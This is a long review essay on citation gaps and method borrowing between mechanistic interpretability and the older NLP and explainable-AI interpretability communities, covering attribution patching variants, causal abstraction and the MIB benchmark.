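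Hu and colleagues also observe that research on image classifiers followed a similar path to neuroscience. Researchers first found single units that responded to recognizable things, then learned that such a unit may contribute little to the result, and then turned to interventions and larger groups of units. The charge of repeating known errors therefore applies more widely than the critics usually intend. NLP researchers, too, discovered something neuroscientists had been discussing for years when they found that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use.

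In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) criticize both old and new methods. They used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. Researchers claimed to test faithfulness in 56% of the papers and included a user study in 11%. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

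They count mechanistic interpretability as part of explainable AI. It made up 19% of the papers, about the same share as saliency maps and other methods that score input features. Their main complaint is that researchers across the field invent methods before deciding what the methods are for. They direct this criticism at people who promise useful explanations to someone, and largely exempt research that tries to understand networks for scientific reasons. A team like DeepMind's, which now works on practical problems, has less claim to that exemption than Olah's did in 2020.

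### An audit that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have compared the two communities directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues may already have the data for a first attempt, because they recorded each paper's topic and whether its authors claimed to test faithfulness. If, say, 80% of mechanistic papers and 40% of saliency papers claimed to do so, the defence would look much stronger. But these percentages would only count claims, so a weak test would count as much as a good one.

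A better audit would match papers from each community by year, type of model and kind of claim. For example, it would compare a mechanistic paper's claim that an attention head causes a behaviour with the same claim in an NLP paper, not with a saliency map. Reviewers who didn't know which community each paper came from would then read the full text and record which tests the researchers ran.

Much of the checklist for judging this evidence already exists. Barez and colleagues recommend four tests for a set of components. Removing them should harm the behaviour more than removing the same number of random components. Keeping only them should preserve the behaviour. Swapping their activations between inputs should change the output to match. Finally, these interventions should have little effect on unrelated behaviours. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) adds checks on new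 data and on whether a repeated search finds the same circuit. Its example, an account of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, passes most of the checks but fails the one for repeated searches. An audit of this dispute should also record whether researchers compared their method with the best simple alternative, because sparse autoencoders did worst in that comparison.

If the defence is right, mechanistic papers will include more of these tests than the papers they are matched with. The difference would probably be large for papers on saliency maps and much smaller, if there is any, for the causal work in NLP.

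Testing the critics' claim about repeated errors requires a different comparison. Several of the errors were first reported at a known date, such as when researchers found that probes can succeed on random networks. One could check whether later papers open to the same error avoided it more often when they cited the original warning. If they did not, the missing citations would be mainly a question of credit.

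## How large the citation gap is and what caused it

Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between mechanistic interpretability and either of the older communities. Critics have good examples of missing citations, but they chose them for that reason, so the examples can't show how common the problem is. Among the best-known papers, Burns and colleagues cited no earlier work on probing, but Meng and colleagues cited the source of their patching method and Nanda cited integrated gradients.

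### Indirect evidence

Saphra and Wiegreffe give three examples of guides that start in 2021 or 2022, one of them a podcast interview. A reading list that starts in 2021 leaves out Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the first uses of activation patching. These guides are probably the most useful indirect evidence, because they concern what newcomers read. But three examples are a small sample, and a student can find older papers through the references in newer ones.

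Stephen Casper's evidence comes from *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of research on the insides of neural networks that he wrote with Räuker and colleagues. Only 1 of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and the AI safety community had done a significant part of the work in only 4. Casper wanted to show how little of the subject his community was working on, and the counts do suggest this. They don't measure citations, since people can work on a narrow topic and still cite everything relevant to it. They also depend on how the survey divided the subject, since splitting circuits into three subsections would have changed the first count to 3 of 23.

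Saphra found that ICML 2020 papers referred to computer vision much more often than to ACL work. This finding is about machine learning in general, and it came before mechanistic researchers moved to language models. If those researchers later overlooked ACL papers, they may have picked up the habit from the wider field.

### Citation studies of neighbouring fields

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, asked whether interpretability research influences the rest of NLP. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences, then added the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. A classifier predicted the topic of each added paper from its title and abstract. It correctly separated interpretability and analysis papers from the others 78% of the time on one test set and 88% on another.

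Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of those who didn't, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas.

A mechanistic researcher who looked for the ACL literature on interpretability would have found it easily, but we can't tell from Mosbach and colleagues' study whether mechanistic researchers looked. The study includes a mechanistic paper only if it cites, or is cited by, one of the ACL or EMNLP papers they started from, so a paper that neither cited this literature nor was cited by it would be missing. They acknowledge that they did not start from machine-learning conferences, the BlackboxNLP workshop, LessWrong, the AI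 Alignment Forum or Anthropic's posts.

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected more than 5,100 papers on explainable AI through 2022. Jacovi searched for papers that matched at least two phrases from a list that included "saliency", "feature attribution", "explainable AI" and "interpretability", but not "mechanistic", "circuit" or "probing". The title *Interpretability in the Wild*, for example, gives only one match. Jacovi also added papers from existing reading lists and by following citations, which may have brought in some mechanistic work.

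Jacovi used the collection to compare academic disciplines. Computer scientists working on explainable AI cited psychologists in the field more often than psychologists cited them, while medical researchers cited computer scientists more often than the reverse. The comparison doesn't show how mechanistic interpretability researchers cite. But Jacovi warns that the search probably missed papers that use different terminology, which is the problem critics say new names cause.

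In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) started with Jacovi's collection and added papers with citation links to at least two papers in it. This gave them 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. They used software to find groups of papers closely linked by citations, then looked for groups that exchanged few citations with the rest.

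One of the most isolated groups was about diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images. A separate review had found that none of the systems it examined for this purpose was fit for clinical use, because of flaws in how researchers had applied machine learning. Cunningham and Greene see this as an example of the harm isolation can do, though it doesn't prove that isolation caused the flaws.

They also estimated how often each pair of groups should cite each other, based on how similar their texts and their links to other groups were. They called a large shortfall in citations a knowledge gap. Research on counterfactual explanations (which describe what would have changed a decision) had several knowledge gaps with computer vision.

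None of the silos or gaps the study lists involves a group identified as mechanistic interpretability. This isn't evidence that mechanistic researchers were well connected, because the study used Jacovi's search terms and most early mechanistic work was published on blogs. The idea of a shortfall is still useful, because two groups that rarely cite each other have a problem only if their work is similar enough that we should expect more citations.

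### How to measure the gap directly

The closest model for a direct study is Gehrmann's *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which concerns two other fields, reward models and evaluation metrics. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, while an evaluation metric scores them to measure how good the model is. Gehrmann argues that researchers in the two fields use different terms for the same methods and repeat each other's mistakes. Gehrmann also co-wrote the 2020 study of gender bias that introduced patching to NLP.

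To test the complaint, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the papers they cited for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models went to other work on reward models.

Gehrmann then checked whether the separation had done any harm. A paper introducing a benchmark for reward models had concluded that hard translation examples needed more sophisticated methods, but it hadn't tested any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tested a small, three-year-old metric, which picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. A study of mechanistic interpretability would need a similar test, because a low citation count doesn't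 show that the research suffered.

The study would have to sort papers by their lead authors' backgrounds, as Saphra and Wiegreffe do, because the accusation is about people. Gehrmann's keywords wouldn't separate the two communities, since both write about probes, neurons and interpretability. Sorting papers by topic wouldn't work either. Barez and colleagues now count papers by Hinton from 1986 and Elman from 1991 as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, so a classifier might include papers decades older than the field's name.

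Co-authorship could help with the sorting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses it to study the separation between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, and argues that it reflects real engagement more directly than citations, which are noisy. But it couldn't replace citations here, because the complaint is about what people read and credited. Yonatan Belinkov, for example, wrote papers with Meng and still complained about missing citations elsewhere.

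The next step would be to decide what each paper should have cited. Suppose reviewers who know both literatures identify 20 earlier papers relevant to a mechanistic paper, 15 from NLP and 5 from the mechanistic community.

| | NLP papers cited | Mechanistic papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Author who overlooks NLP | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Author who cites little of anything | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

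Both authors cite three NLP papers, but only the first has a citation gap that supports the critics. Reviewers could also check the citations in NLP and explainable AI papers to measure the gap in the other direction.

This is a manageable amount of reading for recent years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 across three venues. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to find ACL 2025 papers related to interpretability or explainability, and it identified 108 out of 1,978. Most of the complaints are about 2021 to 2023, but those years would be harder because much of the mechanistic work is in posts, and someone would have to collect the references and links by hand.

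### Why mechanistic researchers missed older papers

The likely reasons mechanistic researchers overlooked ACL papers are how they learned the subject and who checked their work. Lack of access can't explain it, because the papers are free to read online.

Casper had often heard people in the AI safety interpretability community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces experience with projects, but thought this advice was likely to create blind spots. If the advice was common, it would directly explain the citation gap. The evidence is one person's recollection, though he knew the community well.

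Many of these junior researchers also entered the field by a different route. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) has been a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. A doctoral student in NLP usually has a supervisor who knows the probing papers and may have written some of them. Someone with a mechanistic mentor and a grant from a funder interested in AI risk may never meet anyone who knows those papers. This seems plausible, and the direct study could test it by comparing papers by people who entered through MATS with papers by those who entered through a PhD.

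Publishing on forums removed another check. A conference reviewer may reject a paper for ignoring earlier work, but a researcher can publish a forum post the day they finish writing it. Commenters can point out missing references, as one did when the post on causal scrubbing didn't cite causal abstraction. But they can do this only if they know the older literature, and an AI safety forum attracts fewer people who do.

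Mechanistic researchers had some good reasons to avoid conferences. Qualitative work was hard to publish, as Nanda had complained. From 2018, the ACL also restricted preprints, which are versions of papers posted online before publication. According to ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL conferences, authors could not post or advertise a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until review ended. This was a serious disadvantage for people used to sharing results immediately. ACL dropped the restriction for papers submitted after 12 January 2024.

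The rule did affect researchers' behavior. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) checked 46,923 papers from ACL venues and found that the share with a preprint online during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the rule discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to NLP venues, where reviewers would have been most likely to notice missing citations. But it was probably a minor cause of the citation gap, because it didn't stop anyone from reading ACL papers, and mechanistic researchers who went to general machine-learning conferences still had reviewers.

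### The gap in the other direction

NLP researchers also failed to cite mechanistic work, often because they didn't know it existed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the NLP community as mostly unaware of mechanistic research at first. Saphra and Wiegreffe say NLP researchers were also mostly unaware of the forums where mechanistic researchers posted, and suggest that their absence may have led mechanistic researchers to conclude mistakenly that they weren't interested. In 2023 Belinkov publicly replied that NLP researchers were interested, and asked mechanistic researchers to submit to BlackboxNLP and the main NLP conferences.

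Invitation-only workshops and private chat groups had the same effect, since people can't cite a discussion they never heard about. Even those who found a relevant post could have trouble citing it. The short LessWrong post *citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum* complains that neither site offers an easy way to cite its posts in academic papers.

Some people in AI safety also wanted to keep certain findings private. They argued that understanding a model better makes it easier to improve, and they knew of two AI capabilities papers that had drawn on the work on induction heads. A 2023 proposal was to show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publish safer work widely. Its supporters considered finding another circuit very low risk. Nanda thought the question was worth considering but opposed secrecy, and said that newcomers worried about it far too much. Researchers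 following this proposal would have withheld only a small part of their work, so NLP researchers probably missed less of it because of secrecy than because it was routinely posted on forums.

These causes mostly explain why outsiders missed mechanistic work, but they don't explain why mechanistic researchers missed papers that were already public. NLP researchers also have a better excuse for not knowing about a post on an unfamiliar forum than language model researchers have for not searching the main archive of research on language.

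By 2024 some NLP researchers were reading mechanistic work. Respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues named some mechanistic papers and blog posts as influences. Nobody has measured how often they had cited such work in earlier years.

### Ordinary forgetting

Another possible explanation is that researchers in every fast-moving field neglect older papers. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 NLP papers and found that about 62% of the work they cited was from the previous five years, and only about 17% was more than ten years old. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 fields using about 240 million papers. It found that the average age of cited work had fallen furthest from its peak in NLP (12.8%), followed by machine learning (5.5%). The NLP researchers who complain about forgotten papers therefore work in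 a field whose own citations have shifted unusually far toward recent work.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) found that the average age of references in AI papers fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They think the average fell because AI fields produce new knowledge so quickly, and they don't consider it a bias. Wahle and colleagues found that growth in the number of papers doesn't directly explain the trend.

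Authors may also have an incentive to cite recent work. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that reviewers rated papers as more novel in their experiments when more of the references were recent, and as less novel when more were old. Company funding may matter too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers are more insular and favour recent work more strongly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many leading mechanistic researchers, so a direct study should compare these companies' mechanistic interpretability papers with other company papers to separate the field's citation habits from those of company research in general.

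Ordinary forgetting is a good explanation for some of the omissions. Simon Thorpe's work on distributed coding was 31 years old when *Zoom In* came out, and the first papers on entanglement were at least 8 years old. Few people in machine learning cite papers that old.

Normal forgetting of older papers is a much worse explanation for the neglect of NLP research. When Burns and colleagues released their probe for truth in 2022, amnesic probing was one year old, the control tasks were three, and even Alain and Bengio's paper was only six. NLP researchers take most of their references from the previous five years, and most of this literature was well within that range. The reading lists that Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize also leave out more recent work than normal forgetting would, because guides from 2023 and 2024 that start in 2021 or 2022 go back only about one to three years.

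Many early NLP studies were about recurrent networks, which transformers soon replaced, so papers from before about 2018 may have seemed obsolete. That might excuse leaving out a 2016 paper on what a recurrent network learned about grammar, but not the control tasks or the 2020 work on patching. A probe can memorize words whatever model it is applied to, and the patching work was about transformers.

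The direct study could separate the effect of a paper's age from the effect of its research community by comparing papers from the same year. *Zoom In* and the first two papers on patching all appeared in 2020. If later mechanistic researchers who used patching cited *Zoom In* far more often than the patching papers, age could not explain the difference.

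## What the communities have borrowed since 2022

Despite the missing citations, researchers have brought several methods from explainable AI and NLP into mechanistic interpretability since 2022, and have taken a few methods in the other direction. Readers can check whether the borrowers named their source in each case and whether the borrowing led to any improvement.

### Better estimates of patching

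Researchers have proposed the most fixes for attribution patching, Nanda's fast estimate of activation patching, because its use of gradients can give an important component a score of zero. Three groups have worked on this problem, drawing on different sources.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced the missed components to two causes. One is saturated attention. An attention head turns its scores for earlier words into weights that add up to one. If one word already has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could move the head's attention to another word. To fix this, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less computation than two extra runs.

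The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9, or 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. Kramár's group repeats the estimate while ignoring the gradient through one layer at a time. In a model with twelve layers, the component's own layer would contribute 0, ten others would still give 0.1, and the layer responsible for the cancellation would give 10. These add up to 11, and the method divides by one less than the number of layers, so the component's score rises to 1. (It won't usually recover the true effect so neatly, but it only needs to be large enough for someone to check the component.)

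Kramár and colleagues tested the method by ranking components by their estimated effects and counting how many real patching runs it took to find the largest ones. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the repairs usually improved it further. But they compared only the rankings, and they say they have no evidence about how closely the estimated sizes match the real ones. Because checking every component is often impossible, they also patched random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effect they missed.

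They credited the formula to Nanda and to two papers on pruning networks, from 2016 and 2017. But they cited nothing on saliency maps or integrated gradients, and didn't include integrated gradients in their comparison of methods. This is surprising because Nanda, a co-author, had praised integrated gradients in his original post.

In the same month, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, took their remedy from explainable AI. They scored the connections between components (GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections). They wrote that attribution patching for connections is "essentially identical" to a version of gradient times input, and reasoned that a known improvement to one should improve the other. So they blended the clean and corrupted inputs in five steps and averaged the gradients from each step, as in integrated gradients. Blending the inputs changes all the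 activations together. Samuel Marks and colleagues published a version that blends the activations themselves, which takes longer in deep models and works about as well.

Averaging also solves a problem unrelated to attention. Researchers often measure how far a patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. Before any patching, this distance is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Ordinary attribution patching would therefore score every connection zero. At the blended inputs, the predictions differ from the normal ones, so the gradient becomes informative.

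Hanna and colleagues judged each method by the circuits it found. They kept the connections in a circuit, replaced all the others with their values from a corrupted input, and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (full model's score − corrupted model's score)

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. On a task about matching verbs to their subjects, the circuits found by ordinary attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, while the averaged version didn't have this problem. But on the sentences about Mary and John, circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8, while those based on either estimate levelled off at about 0.6. Real patching also did better than both estimates on the gender-bias test that Vig and colleagues had used in 2020.

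The averaged scores correlated with real patching at above 0.8 on every task, always more strongly than the ordinary scores did. But their errors weren't consistently smaller, and ordinary attribution patching came closer to the full ranking of connections. The averaged version was better at picking out the few dozen most important connections, which are the ones a circuit depends on.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, went further into the explainable AI literature. Two of them work at the Technical University of Berlin, and Nanda is again a co-author. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which explainable AI researchers introduced in 2015 to explain classifiers' decisions pixel by pixel. It starts with the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the activations that contributed to it. Special rules for different kinds of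 layer are meant to keep the total the same. *RelP* keeps Nanda's formula but replaces the gradient with a number from these rules:

effect of patching ≈ (patched activation − original activation) × propagation coefficient

The relevance rule for GELU shows why this can help. GELU, a function used in many language models, multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with x. If patching changes x from −0.75 to 2, the function's output rises by about 2.12, but the gradient predicts almost no change because the function is nearly flat at −0.75. The relevance rule treats the factor as constant at its starting value, about 0.23, so it predicts a rise of 2.75 × 0.23, or about 0.62. This is still much too low, but a researcher looking for important components would no longer miss the effect.

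Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. In these selected results, the first number is the correlation for ordinary attribution patching and the second is for *RelP*.

| Model | Stream between layers | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
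| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Across eight models and three kinds of component, *RelP* did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the difference in the other was small. The estimates improved most for the feed-forward blocks, which process each position in a text separately. The results are much weaker for Qwen2 7B, the largest model, which is worrying because researchers most need a shortcut for large models. The comparisons also used only one task, and a high correlation doesn't show that the estimated sizes are right, since the correlation would be 1 even if every estimate were half the real effect.

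*RelP* credits earlier work thoroughly, citing saliency maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the source of each relevance rule. One of those rules, which explainable AI researchers published for transformers in 2022, treats the divisor in a normalization step as a constant. According to Kramár and colleagues, Nanda's original post on attribution patching recommended the same trick. Researchers in the two fields seem to have reached it at about the same time.

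Of these three papers, the two from 2024 came out in the same month, so the difference between them probably has more to do with who was on each team than with growing awareness of the older field. Yonatan Belinkov, who had worked on patching since 2020 and had complained about missing citations, co-wrote the one that drew on the attribution literature. That paper also got a better method from the literature, so knowing the older work was useful for more than giving credit.

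### Causal abstraction as a common theory

Causal abstraction has spread more widely than any single method. Geiger and colleagues used it in 2020 to test whether BERT followed a particular algorithm, and Chan's team forgot to cite that work two years later. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) bases half of its benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods on causal abstraction.

They explain it with an example from addition. To calculate 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down 2 and carries 1. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If we work through the first sum but use the carry from the second, the answer is 32 instead of 42. Suppose researchers think they know where a language model stores the carry. They run the model on 17 + 25 and replace the activations there with those from 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, this is evidence that they are right. Their score is the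 share of such swaps for which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

The theory applies to different kinds of feature. The carry could be in a few neurons, along a direction, or in some features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers who disagree about the right unit of analysis can test their choices by swapping each of these and comparing the scores.

Geiger and colleagues also developed distributed alignment search, a method for finding the right place to swap activations. The researcher first has to propose an algorithm, as in the original study of BERT. The method then trains a set of directions so that swapping the activations along them produces the answers the algorithm predicts.

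The credit is again clear. Kramár and colleagues cite four of Geiger's papers on the subject, and Geiger is one of *MIB*'s two lead authors. Because of his role, the benchmark is weaker evidence that the theory is widely accepted than if others had chosen it independently. But it still shows that an idea from NLP can now define success for mechanistic methods, including sparse autoencoders.

### Probes and their controls

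Linear probes have found a new use as safety monitors, in Anthropic's work on hidden behaviour and Google DeepMind's on harmful requests. The usual objection to probes, that the model may not use the information they find, matters less here because a monitor only has to raise an alarm at the right time. The older worry that a probe may be detecting something other than its intended target is more serious. For example, a monitor that has learned to treat question marks as a sign of harmlessness will fail when harmless users stop phrasing their requests as questions.

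Mechanistic researchers have been slower to adopt the checks used with older methods, such as repeating an analysis on a network with random weights.

A recent case went better. One team competing on the *MIB* benchmark at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop extended Geiger's method with non-linear functions. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report large gains on a test of facts about cities, where the average score for isolating a city's country in Llama 3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. But they warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, even one that isn't in the model, and they compare this with the memorization problem in probing.

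Hewitt and Liang had designed their control tasks to measure this problem. As with their probes, a simpler function did about as well as the more flexible one. Arad and colleagues warn about the problem alongside their results and call for more controls, but they don't report any, so it is still unclear how much of the gain is real.

### What other fields took from circuit research

*RelP* also contains the clearest example of a transfer out of mechanistic interpretability. Besides testing individual components, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, using autoencoders that Marks and colleagues had trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. The task was again to match verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

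Traditional relevance propagation would have shown which words in the sentence affected the verb. A circuit of features also shows some of what happens in between, in units that a person can try to label. *RelP* found circuits about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, without needing ten steps of averaging. However, the autoencoders failed to reconstruct part of the activations, and removing that part from the stream between layers badly damaged the model's performance.

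Other explainable AI researchers have begun to work on circuits too. Wojciech Samek, who helped introduce relevance propagation in 2015, co-wrote a 2025 paper that uses it for pruning and circuit discovery. Oliver Eberle, one of the Berlin researchers behind *RelP*, co-wrote a paper the same year on describing neurons and features that respond to several concepts, and its title uses the mechanistic term "polysemanticity". The exchange therefore goes in both directions, but these few researchers are closely connected, so their papers don't show how common it is.

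NLP researchers had adopted the idea of circuits earlier. Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita developed a way to trace "information flow routes" through a language model without patching. Their method keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. It therefore needs little compute, but Mueller and colleagues found that it usually did worse than attribution methods. By their measure of how closely a circuit matches the full model, it beat randomly chosen connections in 8 of 11 tests.

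The communities' vocabularies have also mixed, and the older words have survived better than Casper feared. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list "feature disentanglement" among the main tasks of mechanistic interpretability and define it as resolving polysemanticity. Kramár and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as a way to build "disentangled" representations. One of the datasets in *MIB* has "entanglements" in its full name. A student who starts with any of these is now more likely to search for the older term. But the word "disentangling" blurs the difference between entanglement and superposition.

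### Shared workshops and a shared benchmark

In 2023 the organizers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the division between the two communities. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had begun to engage with general machine-learning conferences but not with specialized NLP venues.

The communities mixed more at meetings in 2024. Nanda, Geiger and the NLP researcher Mor Geva helped organize the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. David Bau, one of the researchers behind the work on editing facts, helped organize a series of workshops in New England. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the speakers at such meetings often include longtime NLP interpretability researchers.

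Researchers from each community also published at the other's workshop. Belinkov's paper with Hanna and Pezzelle appeared at the ICML workshop. The same year, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy, whose work grew out of circuit research, published a paper on attribution patching at BlackboxNLP. By 2026, the ICML workshop also had posters on linear probes.

*MIB* has gone furthest in testing methods from different communities in the same way. Its 23 authors include Belinkov, Hanna and Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the history of the split. Half of the benchmark evaluates methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues use each method to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measure the circuits' faithfulness in much the same way as Hanna and colleagues did. One of their two scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across these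 sizes, so lower is better. The table gives some results for sentences about two people and for simple multiple-choice questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
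| Attribution patching, averaged over blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the methods below it in the table are meant to estimate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many connections change at once. The methods that estimate it share the second limitation. So a close match with real patching, which *RelP* and others use as their standard, doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

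The method that averages over blended inputs had the best combined result across both scores and all the tasks. NLP researchers had introduced the causal test that the method estimates, a mechanistic interpretability researcher had found the shortcut for estimating it, and explainable AI researchers had worked out the averaging in 2017. The result is strong evidence that the communities gain from reading each other's work.

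The other half of the benchmark compares ways of finding a particular variable, such as the carry in addition. Geiger's distributed alignment search generally did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question, Geiger's method averaged 76% on Gemma 2, compared with 63% for neurons and 54% for autoencoder features. On the carry, all three scored between 31% and 33% in the same model, so none had really found it.

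Hanna and Geiger, who developed the two winning methods, also helped build the benchmark. This doesn't make the results wrong, and other people can submit their own methods to be scored on hidden test data. But Geiger's method trains its directions to maximize the same score that the benchmark uses, which gives it an advantage over features trained for another purpose. The researchers also used that score to choose among the autoencoders' features, which helped the autoencoders somewhat. The autoencoders' poor results agree with the comparisons that Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues had published that year.

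The BlackboxNLP competition shows how much interest this common standard attracted. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and one team submitted two for finding variables. One entry combined several kinds of attribution patching with a method that learns which connections to remove. When tested with GPT-2 on sentences about names, it scored 2.43 on the benchmark's measure of how much a circuit contributes to performance, compared with 2.30 for real patching. Another entry ignored connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others, because their scores were unreliable.

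These are useful improvements, but the turnout was low. Two of the competition's organizers were also on one of the circuit teams, and several researchers were on both the team that combined methods and the team that worked on variables. The benchmark was only a few months old, so this may change. For now, it is easier to show that some well-connected researchers work across the old boundary than that the two communities as a whole do.

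### Two explanations for the mixing

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the clash between mechanistic and NLP researchers led to "a productive dialogue" and encouraged both sides to rethink and combine their methods. Their history of the dispute gives no examples of this, but the *MIB* benchmark and the work on attribution patching are good ones.

Saphra and Wiegreffe offer a less flattering explanation. NLP researchers had strong reasons to adopt the newcomers' name, they write: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They quote the computer scientist Sasha Rush, who noticed that people about to start a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Many NLP researchers began using the term to show that they were part of the conversation. Jacob Andreas, who had joked in 2023 about reinventing probing, wrote in 2024 that mechanistic research seemed to differ from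 other interpretability research mainly in its authors' social network.

The acknowledgements in these papers show that money and training passed between the communities. Hanna had a fellowship from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported his paper with Pezzelle and Belinkov through an AI alignment grant, and also supported the BlackboxNLP competition. *RelP* began with experiments that its first author did with support from the MATS programme. This doesn't show that anyone chose a topic or a name for the money, and the researchers may well have wanted to do this work anyway. But someone who wanted to continue a line of NLP research had a good practical reason to present it as mechanistic.

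The two explanations are compatible, and both seem right about language models. Researchers from the two communities now write papers together, test their methods on the same tasks and usually cite each other, mostly under the newer name. *MIB*, for example, presents the patching procedure of Vig and colleagues as a baseline for mechanistic interpretability, although the 2020 paper came from NLP. A newcomer could easily conclude that mechanistic researchers invented the procedure, but anyone who follows the citation will find the original. The change of name has therefore done less harm here than in the reading lists that began in 2021.

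The communities still differ somewhat in their interests. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that NLP researchers are more likely to use ideas from linguistics and formal language theory, while mechanistic researchers are especially interested in how abilities develop during training. Each subject also interests some researchers in the other community.

The case for a merger with explainable AI is much weaker. Mechanistic research borrowed a set of formulas for scoring components, and a few explainable AI groups borrowed mainly circuits and sparse features in return. None of these transfers concerned how people understand or use explanations, which is a large part of explainable AI. Even researchers who borrow from both fields disagree about how they are related. *RelP* introduces them as two fields, one more recent than the other, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat mechanistic interpretability as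 a part of explainable AI. They also say that academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic", which suggests that the label has not taken over the whole subject.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation can be tested if the incentives change. They warned in 2024 that the AI safety community might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and move some of its funding elsewhere. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned away from full reverse engineering, though they still study models' internals. If funders follow them and NLP researchers then stop using the term "mechanistic interpretability" but continue the same experiments, the incentives probably explained much of the term's spread.
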